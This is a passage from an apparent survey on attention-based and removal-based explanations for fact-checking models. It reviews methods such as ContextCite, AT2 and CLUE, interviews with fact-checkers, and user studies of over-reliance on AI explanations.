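The guarantee holds if the model's output is "stable", meaning the higher-order terms of its response shrink fast enough. Liaw and colleagues found behaviour consistent with this in Llama-3.2-1B, a very small language model, but warn that it depends on how one implements partial switching off.

### Fitting a linear model to random removals

Another way to save passes is to remove many pieces at once and work out afterwards which mattered. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) does this for language models that answer from a supplied text. It divides the text into d sources, usually sentences, and proceeds as follows.

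1. Draw a random vector v of zeros and ones, so that each source has an even chance of staying in.
2. Delete the sources marked 0 and compute f(v), the probability that the model still gives to its original response.
3. Convert this into a logit, g(v) = ln[f(v) / (1 − f(v))], because a linear model can take any value and a probability cannot.
4. Repeat for n random vectors and fit the linear model ĝ(v) = b + Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ.

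The coefficient wᵢ is the score of source i. The fitting method, LASSO, penalises the total size of the coefficients and so sets many of them to zero. This suits the problem because a response usually depends on only a few sources, even in a long text. In one example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 removals were enough to fit a model for 98 sentences. Two sentences accounted for most of the response, and the effect of removing both was close to the sum of their separate effects.

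Cohen-Wang and colleagues evaluate a set of scores in two ways. The top-k drop, which is similar to comprehensiveness, is the fall in the response's log-probability when the k highest-scoring sources are removed. The linear datamodeling score (LDS) is the Spearman correlation, over random subsets of the sources, between the summed scores of the sources that remain and the probability the model gives the response. LDS tests the whole set of scores, not only the highest ones.

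The Eiffel Tower claim has only eight subsets, so a linear model can be fitted to all of them, here without the LASSO penalty. The coefficients are −1.22 for Paris, 2.24 for the date and −0.29 for the company. Over the eight subsets, the attention weights have an LDS of 0.18 and the fitted coefficients 0.94, but the coefficients were tested on the same data they were fitted to, which favors them.

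The intercept b is less trustworthy. It is 0.26, which suggests that the claim alone leans towards "refuted", but the model's actual logit without any pieces is −0.5. The sentence about Paris matters only when the date is there to compete with. A linear model can't represent this interaction, so part of the error ends up in the intercept.

Random subsets help with duplicates. In the earlier example with two copies of the date, removing one copy lowers the logit by only 0.62, while the linear fit gives each copy an effect of 1.42 because half of the subsets lack the other copy. But the fit overstates the effect of removing both, predicting a fall of 2.85 when the actual fall is 1.70.

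The main drawback is that a fit holds for one response only. Every new response needs its own removals, 32 or more of them.

### Learning how far to trust each head

*Learning to Attribute with Attention*, which Cohen-Wang and colleagues published in 2025, takes a middle course between attention and removal. Their method, AT2, runs the removal experiments once, uses them to learn which attention heads are good guides to influence, and afterwards needs only the attention weights. The score of source i is

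scoreᵢ = Σₗ Σₕ θₗₕ Aₗₕ(i).

Aₗₕ(i) is the total attention of head h in layer l to the source, averaged over the response. The coefficient θₗₕ sets how much the score relies on that head. Training starts with all the coefficients equal, which reduces the formula to plain averaged attention. It then adjusts them so that the summed scores of the remaining sources correlate as closely as possible with the logit of the original response.

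In the earlier example, one head had weights of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090 on the three pieces, and the other had 0.05, 0.90 and 0.05. If training gives these heads coefficients of −1 and 2, the scores are −0.57 for Paris, 1.56 for the date and 0.01 for the company. Unlike attention weights, these scores can be negative, so they can mark a piece that counts against the output.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues trained AT2 on 2,000 examples with 32 removals each, which took about 64,000 forward passes. Fitting a separate linear model to each response, also with 32 removals, would take as many passes for 2,000 responses. Beyond that number, AT2 needs far less computation. For Llama-3.1-8B on one GPU, scoring a response with AT2 took less than half the time of a forward pass and about an eighth of the time of a backward pass, even when the software had to recompute the attention weights.

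The AT2 experiments covered summarization and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also covered a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, where the sources included the model's own intermediate reasoning. AT2 did better than averaged attention and gradients on both measures, and about as well as a separate linear fit with a substantial number of removals. Averaged attention was a reasonable guide for some models and a poor one for others, including Phi-3.5-mini, and a developer can't tell from the weights alone which kind of model they have.

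Kang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, applied the same idea to models that reason about images, with image regions as the sources. In their results for Qwen3-VL-8B, averaged over five kinds of task, the difference was large.

| Method | LDS | Top-5 drop | Seconds per 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.31 | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Averaged attention | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.020 |
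| Gradient of the input | 0.64 | 0.76 | 2.80 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.71 | 0.89 | 2.60 |
| Token activation maps | 0.69 | 0.99 | 1.90 |
| Learned head coefficients | 0.72 | 1.00 | 0.024 |

Averaged attention predicts removal effects not much better than random scores do. Random scores may do better than zero because, if they are all positive, their sum grows as more of the image remains. With learned coefficients, the same attention weights predict removal effects as well as methods that take about a hundred times as long. Results were similar for the other three models. The attention weights therefore contain a good deal of information about influence, but plain averaging loses most of it.

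### Where the learned scores fail

The coefficients depend on the tasks used to train them. Kang and colleagues trained on one kind of task at a time, such as mathematics or documents, and found an LDS of 0.70 to 0.74 on the same kind but 0.53 to 0.65 on the others. Training on a mixture of all five kinds restored the higher figures. Cohen-Wang and colleagues, however, found that coefficients trained on a general set of instructions worked about as well as coefficients trained on the task itself, possibly because their tasks all involved answering from text.

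A more worrying weakness is that when the image models were reasoning toward a wrong answer, the match between predicted and actual removal effects got worse from about a fifth of the way through. Someone using an explanation to catch a mistake would therefore be relying on it where it is least accurate. Kang and colleagues had trained only on examples with correct answers, which could be part of the cause.

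Cohen-Wang and colleagues name two limits of their method. The formula adds up separate contributions, so it misses interactions between sources. A model also attends to information relevant to other likely outputs, not only the one it produces. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.5 and "dog" 0.4, it probably attends to evidence for both. A fact-checking model that gives similar probabilities to "supported" and "refuted" would do the same.

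AT2 also uses only the attention weights, not the value vectors, so it can miss differences in what the retrieved pieces say. If a search returned one sentence dating the tower to 1889 and another dating it to 1899, and every head attended to them equally, both would get the same score, even though one pushes towards "refuted" and the other towards "supported". The learned coefficients capture what attention from a given head usually means, so they don't account for pieces that are exceptions.

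Finally, the method needs access to the attention weights, or at least to the internal vectors needed to recompute them. Developers who use a model only through a company's interface usually have neither.

### Rescaling the weights inside a classifier

AT2 leaves the model alone and changes how a developer reads it. An earlier approach changed the classifier. Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, gave every word in the vocabulary a score of its own, which the classifier learns during training and which doesn't depend on the surrounding text. The weighted sum becomes

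c = Σᵢ aᵢsᵢhᵢ,

where hᵢ is the encoder's vector for word i and sᵢ is now the word's learned score (not the matching score from before). They tried this with five datasets, five encoders and two attention mechanisms, and accuracy stayed about the same.

They then removed words in order of importance until the prediction changed. When they ranked words by attention weight times gradient, they had to remove 41 percent of the words for the ordinary models with dot-product attention, and 21 percent after the simplest form of rescaling. With the other attention mechanism, the share fell from 32 to 17 percent. Raw weights improved much less, from 60 to 52 percent with dot-product attention and from 44 to 39 percent with the other mechanism. When they removed only the top-ranked word, raw weights did slightly worse after rescaling. Removing that word changed 4.3 percent of predictions instead of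 5.4 with dot-product attention, and 7.3 percent instead of 8.4 with the other mechanism.

The improvement is mostly in the gradient-based ranking. This is expected because the model now multiplies each vector by aᵢsᵢ, and the raw weight is only one factor in that product. Rescaling also improved the other explanation methods in most cases, which suggests that the new classifiers' predictions were just easier to change by removing words. The approach also needs items that recur, so it could learn a score for each legal rationale in a set, but not for a passage that a search has just found.

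### How a language model produces a citation

A language model can also name its sources by writing a marker such as "[1]" after a statement. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B that determine whether it writes one. They asked each simple factual question twice, once with a document that contained the answer and once with an irrelevant document of the same form. They then copied internal activations from one run into the other, a method called activation patching, and measured how far the model's preference for opening a citation over ending the sentence moved from one run's value towards the other's.

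No single component controlled the citing behaviour. Disrupting one attention head in layer 15 removed more than 60 percent of it, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10 to 30 percent. Much seemed to depend on whether the document and the question mentioned the same entity. When the document is "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", the model in effect marks the word "Uganda" in the question as a repeat, and later layers use that mark. The internal representation at the answer was not among the most decisive, although one would expect a faithful citation to originate there.

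Amplifying the components relevant to citation by a factor of 1.2 also produced more than 90 percent of the missing citations, with almost no change in whether the answers were right. Damping these components removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations, again without much effect on the answers.

van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing may run alongside answering as a separate process based on shallow cues. The evidence for shallow cues is suggestive, but the relevant and irrelevant documents differed in the entity they named, so the design was bound to bring out entity matching. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would be a harder test. They also did not trace how the model produces the answer, so the two processes may share more than it seems. On harder questions with several documents, amplifying the same components raised the share of correct answers too, from 55 to 64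 percent.

The attention heads that produce a citation are not necessarily the ones through which a passage influenced the answer. AT2 selects heads by their effect on the answer. Removal experiments can test a model's own citations just as they can test attention weights.

### Scoring evidence in fact-checkers

In *Explaining the Role of Evidence in Data-Driven Fact-Checking*, Bussotti, Baraldi and colleagues (2026) study the case closest to a knowledge-augmented classifier. They kept each claim fixed, gave the fact-checker different subsets of the evidence, and used SHAP and LIME to score each piece of evidence from the resulting verdicts. The three fact-checkers were RoBERTa, Llama 3.1 70B and GFCE, a smaller transformer trained to judge claims and select evidence at the same time.

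In 13 of 15 comparisons, GFCE's own selections matched the gold evidence less well than the SHAP and LIME scores did. As with ATTUN's comparison, this measures agreement with annotators, not faithfulness, and the researchers had used gold evidence from 100 training claims to choose the score above which a piece counted as useful. Still, the result suggests that a trained explanation component can miss information that can be recovered from the verdicts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, asked to list the evidence it had used, matched the gold evidence best overall, but Bussotti and colleagues give the same warning, that the list doesn't establish what drove the verdict.

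When RoBERTa refuted claims from the two-label version of Feverous, useful evidence accounted for most of the score, but when it supported them, useful evidence contributed little and only the intercept was clearly different from zero. The model may be choosing "supported" whenever it finds nothing to refute the claim. A display of the top-weighted pieces of evidence would look equally convincing beside either verdict. On the real-world claims of AVeriTeC, the intercept dominated for every label.

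Bussotti and colleagues avoid calling the intercept the effect of the claim, since it also includes the model's default tendencies. The invented example supports their caution, because its fitted intercept had the wrong sign. Exact Shapley values avoid that error because they start from the model's real output without evidence. A developer can also get that output directly by running the model once with no evidence.

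They used 500 subsets per explanation, or 100 for Llama, which took a few seconds for RoBERTa and tens of seconds for larger models. They considered this impractical for models behind a paid interface. Claims with little evidence have far fewer distinct subsets, though, with only 32 for five pieces of evidence. The study shows that removal-based scores are workable for fact-checkers, but it did not score raw attention weights, so it does not show how much worse those would have been.

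### From generated answers to verdicts

Most of the results for attention come from generated text, and applying them to verdicts requires several assumptions. The mathematics is easy to adapt by replacing the probability of the response with the probability of the verdict, but the model may behave differently. A model that answers "21 yards" has usually copied the figure from a sentence and is unlikely to produce it without that sentence. A classifier with two labels outputs one of them whatever the input. Removal effects on verdicts may therefore be smaller and harder to learn from, especially where the direct path is strong.

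Reusing coefficients across tasks also assumes that the same heads matter in each. Heads that copy a name into an answer may not be the ones that detect a contradiction between a claim and a passage. Given how coefficients transferred between tasks in Kang and colleagues' experiments, a developer would do better to train them on claims and verdicts, including claims that the model gets wrong.

Even with good coefficients, AT2's scores would show which pieces matter more but not whether any of them matters much. This is because AT2's training rewards correlation, which stays the same if all the scores double. The two Eiffel Tower models that differ only in their direct path would get the same AT2 scores, although removing the date reverses the verdict in only one of them.

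Raw attention weights remain useful for a first ranking because they take almost no extra computation and are often better than chance at finding pieces worth testing. To count as attribution, they need to be checked against the effects of removing pieces, on the same model and task and including claims not used for fitting. Each individual explanation also needs its own test, which involves removing the top piece and any copies to see whether the verdict becomes less probable, and running the model once with no pieces.

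In the Eiffel Tower example, this procedure would reject the sentence about Paris and accept the date. It saves no passes over removing each piece in turn when there are only three, but with fifty it could take four or five passes instead of 51. The risk is that the decisive piece is too far down the list to be tested.

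## What fact-checkers need from an explanation

Removal experiments can show which piece of knowledge a verdict depended on. A fact-checker still has to decide whether the verdict is right and, if it is, show editors and readers why. An explanation is useful if it helps someone reach and defend the right verdict. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, calls this quality "utility" and treats it as separate from faithfulness and plausibility.

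Suppose a model labels as "supported" the claim that the Eiffel Tower was completed in 1899, because a search returned a blog with that date. Showing the blog's sentence would be faithful and would persuade anyone who believes the blog, but it would lead them to the wrong verdict. An encyclopedia's sentence giving the date as 1889 would be useful even if the model relied on stored knowledge instead to refute the claim, because a fact-checker could cite the sentence and publish the right verdict.

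### Explanations that let people check the verdict

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) argues that an explanation helps a person make a decision only as far as it lets them verify the system's answer. Its main example is a system that answers whether there is a way through a maze. Finding a path can take a long search, but anyone can quickly check a path that the system has drawn. Similarly, a reader who trusts the source can check an answer against a sentence that gives the year as 1889, without using the attention weight beside it.

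The maze example also shows the limits of such checks. If the system draws a path that runs into a wall, there may still be another way through. Similarly, a reader can verify "refuted" from a passage, but no passage can verify "not enough information", because that verdict depends on what the search did not find. Fok and Weld also imagine a maze with three exits, where the system names the nearest one. They expect that drawing the path to that exit would help little, but that drawing the shortest path to each exit would help a lot. Likewise, to check a claim that the Eiffel Tower was the tallest structure of its time, a reader needs the heights of other structures as well as the tower's.

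Fok and Weld consider an explanation's faithfulness less important for a single decision than whether it lets people check the answer. They accept that faithful explanations may help people debug or audit a model. Fact-checkers have reasons to want both qualities, since they judge individual claims but also use the same tools repeatedly.

### The "Show Me the Work" interviews

For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten professionals from five continents in June and July 2024. Eight worked for fact-checking organisations and two were freelance investigative journalists, and they had 2 to 12 years of experience. In interviews of about an hour, they were asked to describe a claim they had recently checked, the tools they used and what those tools should explain. No new themes appeared after the eighth interview. The sample is small, all the interviews were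 in English, and people cannot always describe their own work accurately.

All ten fact-checkers talked about the quality of evidence. They look for primary sources, such as court documents, official statistics and original videos. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". The director of a Polish organisation checks whether a dataset covers the right period and whether anyone has criticised its methods or modified it. When documents don't settle a claim, fact-checkers contact officials or academics. Automated systems tend to rely on Wikipedia, news articles and other secondary sources, so even when an attention display ranks the right piece of evidence first, a fact-checker may not be willing to cite it.

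Several participants found it hard to say how they reach a verdict, and some mentioned instinct. They usually decide together. At one Polish organisation, the whole team has to agree before an article is published. Whatever first made them suspicious, participants defend the verdict with evidence, and the published article makes the research look orderly, though one participant called it chaotic. Their explanations are therefore not complete records of how they reached their verdicts.

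The explanation also depends on the verdict. For a false claim, fact-checkers show how they know it is false and where the false information came from. For a misleading one, they add the missing context. When they cannot verify a claim, some abandon it, while others publish what they found because "the lack of information is also information".

The most prominent theme was that other people must be able to repeat a check. One fact-checker wants readers to "trace every step that we took", down to the page of a database. Some prefer free tools so that readers can use them too. Fact-checkers expect the same of an automated system, which should show what it searched for, which sources it checked and why it selected some of them. An American journalist once received a 20-page paper on deep learning to explain a tool, and could not understand it. She would have understood if told that the tool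 had searched a person's posts from the past 12 months and filtered them by certain keywords.

Eight participants wanted tools to explain their uncertainty. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" one asked. Another said that a bare percentage would make him more sceptical. He would welcome "I'm only 70% sure because...", followed by a reason, such as a report's author having often had papers retracted. However, an Indian fact-checker who was half sure that something was AI-generated said that a tool's high score made him more confident.

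### What a list of attention weights supplies

| What fact-checkers want to know | What attention weights supply |
|---|---|
| Which sources to read first | A ranking of the retrieved pieces, which may be wrong |
| Whether a piece supports or refutes the claim | Nothing, since either can have a high weight |
| Whether a source is reliable | Nothing explicit, even if the model has learned to favour some sources |
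| What the system searched for and did not find | Nothing, since missing documents have no weight |
| How sure the system is, and why | Nothing, since softmax weights add up to 1 in every case |
| How the evidence leads to the verdict | The pieces, but not the steps that connect them |

Ranking sources has some value by itself, because putting the relevant ones first would save fact-checkers time. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which journalists found only 58 percent of a tool's retrieved sentences relevant. Fact-checkers would still open the sources, though. The American journalist said she would click through to each one to check that it matched the AI's claim.

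Showing which source the model used is harder. Sun tested whether highlighted words reveal where a language model found its answer. In one test, the model receives two passages that give different answers, both contradicting what it learned in training, and the highlights should mark the passage whose answer it repeats. Common methods such as gradients did poorly, and passage position and text length affected every method. A new method, MechLight, mostly gave the best results. It uses particular attention heads that carry signals about the use of the text. Sun concludes that highlights can score well on faithfulness and still be poor guides to which passage a model used.

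A fact-checker cannot judge support or certainty from the weights, as a small change to the Eiffel Tower example shows. Suppose a search returns two sentences, each with a weight of 0.5, and the direct path is still −0.5. If both give the year as 1889, each with a push of 4, the probability of "refuted" is 0.97. If one gives 1889 and the other 1899, with pushes of 4 and −4, the probability is 0.38 and the verdict becomes "supported". The display shows the same weights in both cases, although the sentences agree in the first and conflict in the second.

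Developers could meet several of these needs without explaining the model's internal calculations. A log of search terms and websites would show where the system looked, and a date and publisher beside each passage would help readers judge it. But the log would not explain why the search selected one document over another. *Attacks by Content* (2025) finds little work on explaining that choice or why a system rated a source as unreliable.

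### Which needs call for faithfulness

To write up a check, a fact-checker needs sources that readers can inspect and an argument that leads from them to the verdict. A reliable passage can be one of those sources even if the model did not use it. Guo and colleagues similarly distinguish evidence, which is good if it helps to produce the correct verdict, from the justification of a model's output, which is good if it reflects the model's reasoning, whether or not the verdict is correct.

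Fact-checkers need a faithful explanation when they draw conclusions about the tool, such as whether to trust a system that may judge health claims by the website they appear on.

The same applies to finding errors. In *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise* (2026), a fact-checking system made 62 errors on claims for which evidence existed, and it had the complete reference evidence for 56 of them. A list of the retrieved pieces would therefore have looked complete for most of these errors. Finding the cause of such an error requires knowing which piece moved the verdict and in which direction. The researchers prepared the claims and evidence stores themselves, so the proportion may differ in ordinary use.

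The fact-checkers disagreed about how much faithfulness matters. Three wanted explanations they could easily pass on to readers, even if these did not reflect how the tool works internally. The American journalist worried that a tool might describe steps it never took ("is it hallucinating the methodology"). Her worry is justified if a fact-checker publishes those steps, because readers who repeat them may get different results. A tool's account of its search therefore has to be accurate, even when its account of the verdict is only a good argument. A log recorded during the search is more reliably accurate than a description a language model writes afterwards.

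Fact-checkers may publish the output of tools that detect manipulated video as evidence. A Polish fact-checker wanted such a tool to identify the exact moments where something is wrong, such as unnatural lip movements. Readers who can see the flaw don't need to know whether the tool relied on it. But if they can't see one, the article depends on the tool's score, and they need some reason to trust the tool.

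### How CLUE explains uncertainty

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) responds to the demand for reasons for a language model's uncertainty, not just a percentage. Its method, CLUE, points to agreements and conflicts between a claim and its evidence, or between two pieces of evidence.

1. The model reads a claim with two pieces of evidence and assigns probabilities to three verdicts: "supports", "refutes" and "neutral". CLUE measures the uncertainty by their entropy, −Σ p ln p, which is 0 when one verdict has all the probability and 1.10 when all three are equally likely.
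2. CLUE selects the attention head in the final layer that matters most to the verdict. It uses this head's weights to find pairs of phrases from different texts that are strongly linked.
3. Another language model, GPT-4o, labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated.
4. The three pairs with the highest attention scores go into a prompt, and the original model writes an explanation of how they affect its confidence.

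In the example with two sentences about the Eiffel Tower, the entropy would be 0.13 when they agree and 0.66 when they conflict (the maximum for two verdicts is 0.69). CLUE adds a measure of certainty and a label for the relation between texts, both of which attention weights lack. But it still uses attention to choose the phrases, and a strong link between two phrases in one head does not show that the pair affected the model's uncertainty.

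A second version also steers the model's attention during generation. In 100 attention heads, it multiplies the weights outside the chosen phrases by 0.01, then rescales all the weights.

An explanation can cite the same sentence both for and against a claim. *Show me the evidence* (Warren, Shklovski and colleagues, 2026) includes an explanation, produced with CLUE, of a model's verdict on the claim that a windmill could never generate as much energy as went into building it. The model called the claim false with 31 percent certainty. The evidence included a sentence denying that a professor had said this. The explanation first cites the sentence as contradicting the claim, then cites part of it, without the denial, as agreeing with the claim and lowering the model's certainty.

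To test faithfulness, Sun and colleagues inserted random adjectives and adverbs into the inputs, 12 times for each of 600 claims per dataset. They measured how much each insertion changed the entropy and recorded whether the explanation mentioned the new word. Explanations that are faithful to the uncertainty should mention influential words more often, which gives a positive correlation. For comparison, they also used an ordinary prompt that left the model to find the important pairs itself. The table shows the range across three models on health claims (HealthVer) and claims from fact-checking websites (DRUID).

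| Method | HealthVer | DRUID |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | −0.105 to −0.028 | −0.130 to −0.080 |
| CLUE | 0.005 to 0.007 | 0.014 to 0.089 |
| CLUE with steered attention | 0.020 to 0.033 | 0.098 to 0.102 |

CLUE did better than the ordinary prompt in every comparison, but the correlations are very small. Even at the highest, 0.102, mentions of a word account for only about 1 percent of the variation in its effect. The test also does not check whether the conflicts that CLUE names cause the uncertainty. A more direct test would be to rewrite one of two conflicting passages so that they agree, then measure whether the entropy falls.

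Errors in the earlier steps can also reach the explanation. Of 150 phrase pairs the researchers inspected, 35 contained an incomplete or unclear phrase, such as "D" for "vitamin D", and GPT-4o had mislabelled 21. The explanations mentioned 13 of the mislabelled pairs. Even with steered attention, the explanations also covered only 15 to 44 percent of the pairs they were supposed to discuss.

Twelve people recruited online, who were not selected for fact-checking experience, ranked explanations for 40 claims. Each claim had two explanations from CLUE and one from an ordinary prompt, so random rankings would have put a CLUE version first about 67 percent of the time. The raters put one first 73 percent of the time for helpfulness and 68 percent of the time for overall quality. The average ranks for overall quality were also close, at 1.91 and 1.93 for the CLUE versions and 1.97 for the ordinary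 prompt, where lower is better. Agreement among the raters was low, falling below 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1 in 18 of 20 comparisons. The study therefore suggests at most a slight preference for CLUE, and some of the lay participants in *Show me the evidence* found its explanations confusing.

Sun and colleagues say that CLUE covers only uncertainty from conflicting evidence, not, for example, from missing evidence. CLUE would also be unlikely to give the reason the Polish fact-checker had in mind, that a report was by a scientist with retracted papers, unless a retrieved passage mentioned the retractions.

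## Whether explanations help people judge claims

CLUE's raters ranked explanations by how helpful they seemed, so the rankings don't show whether the explanations helped anyone judge a claim correctly. To test this, researchers can ask participants to judge claims that the researchers already know to be true or false, show explanations to only some of the participants, and compare how often each group is right. If participants also see a model's verdict, researchers can measure over-reliance, which is how often people accept a wrong verdict. A low rate means little by itself, because someone who rejects every verdict never accepts a wrong one. A useful explanation leads people to accept correct verdicts much more often than incorrect ones.

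Few of these experiments involve attention weights over retrieved knowledge. Most use highlighted words, heat maps over images or written explanations, so they provide only indirect evidence about attention displays.

### A classifier that checks photos against captions

*Open-Domain, Content-based, Multi-modal Fact-checking of Out-of-Context Images* (Abdelnabi, Hasan and Fritz, 2021) provides the most direct test. Its classifier decides whether a news photo and a caption belong together. Pairing a genuine photo with the wrong caption is an easy way to create misinformation because nobody has to edit the image. The dataset pairs news photos either with their own captions ("pristine") or with captions from other stories ("falsified").

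The classifier searches the web with the photo to find pages where it has appeared, and collects their captions and titles, along with a list of associated entities such as people and places. It also searches with the caption to find up to ten other photos. It then compares the retrieved text with the caption and the retrieved photos with the original photo.

The evidence goes into four memories: one for photos, one for the scenes in those photos, one for entities and one for sentences. Each memory has its own keys, values and softmax weights. It adds a query vector, which represents the photo or caption under examination, to its weighted sum of the evidence, so the query also reaches the memory's output directly. The classifier also includes CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Abdelnabi and colleagues trained it to judge whether the photo and caption match, and it receives no evidence.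 The final layers receive the outputs of the four memories and CLIP side by side.

This design limits what the weights can explain. They add up to 1 within each memory, so a weight of 0.6 on an entity in one memory and 0.3 on a sentence in another does not mean the entity mattered more. No weight measures how much CLIP or the added query vectors contributed to the verdict.

The evidence improves overall accuracy. CLIP alone classified 66.1 percent of the test pairs correctly, and the full classifier 84.7 percent. A model that saw only the evidence scored 53.4 percent, close to chance, so the evidence helps only when compared with the photo and caption. But since CLIP classified about two thirds of the pairs correctly without evidence, many individual verdicts may not have needed it. Abdelnabi and colleagues did not report how removing evidence changed individual verdicts, which would have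 shown which ones depended on it.

### Most attended and least attended evidence

In the first of two studies, eight crowd workers judged 100 random pairs while seeing all the retrieved evidence. They were right 81.0 percent of the time on average, and the classifier scored 80 percent on the same pairs. In earlier work on this dataset, people without evidence averaged 65.6 percent. The difference suggests that the evidence helped, but the earlier work used different people and different pairs. The workers reported that evidence contributed to their decision in 77.2 percent of cases.

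The second study tested the attention weights. The researchers chose another 100 pairs, 50 pristine and 50 falsified, for which the search had returned at least eight items of each type. One group of eight workers saw the four items of each type with the highest weights, while a different group of eight saw the four with the lowest.

| Pairs | Right with most attended evidence | Right with least attended evidence |
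|---|---|---|
| All | 86.2% | 77.7% |
| Falsified | 84.5% | 76.0% |
| Pristine | 88.0% | 79.5% |

The average worker in the first group got eight or nine more pairs right. Abdelnabi and colleagues report no significance test, but they give a spread of 4.9 points for one group and 6.0 for the other. If these are standard deviations across workers, the gap is about three standard errors, so chance differences between the workers are unlikely to explain it.

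This is good evidence that the weights can separate more useful items from less useful ones, but not that they explain the classifier's verdicts. Two models can give the same sentence the same weight even if only one depends on it, as in the earlier example of Models A and B. Workers who saw the top sentence from either model would see the same text and do equally well. The experiment also tested the evidence without the classifier's verdict, so it could not measure over-reliance.

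The study lacked several controls, including a random selection of items. It tested only the two extremes, so we can't tell how much the best items help and how much the worst ones hinder. If four random items of each type had given 85 percent, for example, the attention ranking would have gained readers about one point, and most of the gap would come from the poor items at the bottom. The 81.0 percent from the first study can't serve as this baseline because that study included pairs with little or no useful evidence.

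Studies can compare explanations with random controls. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), a study of people judging whether reviews were deceptive, included a condition that looked the same as its heat-map condition but highlighted random words.

A plain similarity ranking would have been an even more informative control. The classifier scores each item by the inner product of its key with the query, so the top items may be those that most resemble the photo or caption. Abdelnabi and colleagues had already built a simpler classifier that matches queries to evidence using general-purpose vectors, without learned attention. Showing a third group the four items this classifier matched best would have tested whether attention finds anything that ordinary similarity misses. The search engine's own order would have been another easy comparison.

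### Highlighted words and heat maps

Medical experts were less impressed by attention weights in *User Perception of Attention Visualizations* (Carvallo, Parra and colleagues, 2025). Five experts each classified 200 research articles by type, such as systematic review or randomised trial. A transformer suggested a type and a probability, and the interface marked words in the abstract according to their attention weights in the last layer, averaged over the heads.

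After each article, the experts rated the help they had received on a scale from 1 to 5. They gave the predicted probability an average rating above 4 for every type of article. They rated the highlighted words much lower, and those ratings varied with the design. For systematic reviews, shading the background of important words scored 2.58, while drawing a bar under each word scored 1.75, even though bars show a number more precisely. The weights came from the same model throughout, so this difference can only reflect the display.

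The study did not report whether the highlights changed the experts' accuracy. The transformer's average F1 score was 0.97, so the highlights could expose few errors, and a probability from such an accurate model is useful. The low ratings may also reflect the choice of weights, since plain averaging over heads is an unreliable guide to influence. Highlighted words also differ from retrieved evidence, which gives a reader new information, because an expert who has the abstract can already read every word in it.

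Akula and Zhu (2022), in *Attention cannot be an Explanation*, asked whether explanations help people predict when a model will succeed or fail. They divided 180 students into nine groups and showed them all a network's classifications of bird photos. One group received no explanations, five received heat maps of the important parts of each image, and three received other kinds, such as explanations in terms of concepts like stripes. The students then predicted which images the network would classify correctly.

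The heat maps did not do significantly better than no explanation. Two of the other methods did significantly better than the heat maps. One was based on concepts, and the other showed what would have to change in the image for the network to give a different answer. The students also found the heat maps unhelpful, with average usefulness ratings of 1.5 to 2.1 on a scale from 0 to 9, compared with 6.1 to 7.4 for the other three methods.

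Despite its title, the paper does not test attention weights. Its "attention" maps come from methods such as LIME and Grad-CAM, which use altered inputs or gradients and which some critics of attention weights recommend as alternatives. Akula and Zhu chose image classification because earlier studies had found such maps faithful for that task, but they did not measure faithfulness themselves. If the maps were faithful, the result means that people can be shown accurately which parts of an image a network relied on and still be unable to tell when it will fail.

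### Convincing explanations of wrong verdicts

With written explanations, the main concern is over-reliance. Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 crowd workers judge claims that other people had written to be hard to check. Each worker judged 20 claims as true or false under one of five conditions:

- the claim alone;
- the claim with ten paragraphs retrieved from Wikipedia;
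- the claim with ChatGPT's verdict and explanation, which it based on those paragraphs;
- the claim with two ChatGPT explanations, one arguing that it was true and one that it was false;
- the claim with both the paragraphs and the single explanation.

ChatGPT then ran on GPT-3.5, which current models have long surpassed. Its verdicts were right for 78 percent of the claims, and the table separates these claims from the rest. The last column measures how well people's answers distinguished ChatGPT's correct verdicts from its incorrect ones. It subtracts how often people agreed with ChatGPT when it was wrong from how often they agreed when it was right. On a true-or-false question, anyone who answers wrongly when ChatGPT is wrong has agreed with it.

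| Help | Workers right when ChatGPT was right | Workers right when ChatGPT was wrong | Difference in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% | 10 points |
| Paragraphs | 79% | 54% | 33 points |
| One explanation | 87% | 35% | 22 points |
| Two opposing explanations | 73% | 56% | 29 points |
| Paragraphs and one explanation | 87% | 43% | 30 points |

Overall, workers were right on 74 percent of claims with a single explanation and 73 percent with the paragraphs, and with the explanation they took one minute per claim instead of two and a half. But when ChatGPT was wrong, workers with its explanation were right on 35 percent of claims, compared with 49 percent for workers without help. Workers without help also did worse on these claims than on the others, which suggests the claims were harder and explains some of the fall from 87 to 35 percent. The difference between 49 and 35 percent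 is therefore a fairer measure of the harm.

Workers often said that an explanation had looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even when the quotation or the reasoning was wrong. When they caught an error, it was most often because the explanation contradicted itself. For example, one explanation called a claim about the burial of the judge Charles Evans Hughes false and then gave facts that confirmed it.

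Showing people opposing explanations from ChatGPT reduced their over-reliance on it but made them less accurate when it had been right, because it could also argue well for the wrong side. For example, when a claim falsely ranked the baseball manager Joe Torre third in career wins, one explanation wrongly ranked him third and the other correctly ranked him fifth. Adding the paragraphs to a single explanation raised people's accuracy on claims ChatGPT got wrong from 35 to 43 percent, but the difference was not significant with only 16 workers per condition.

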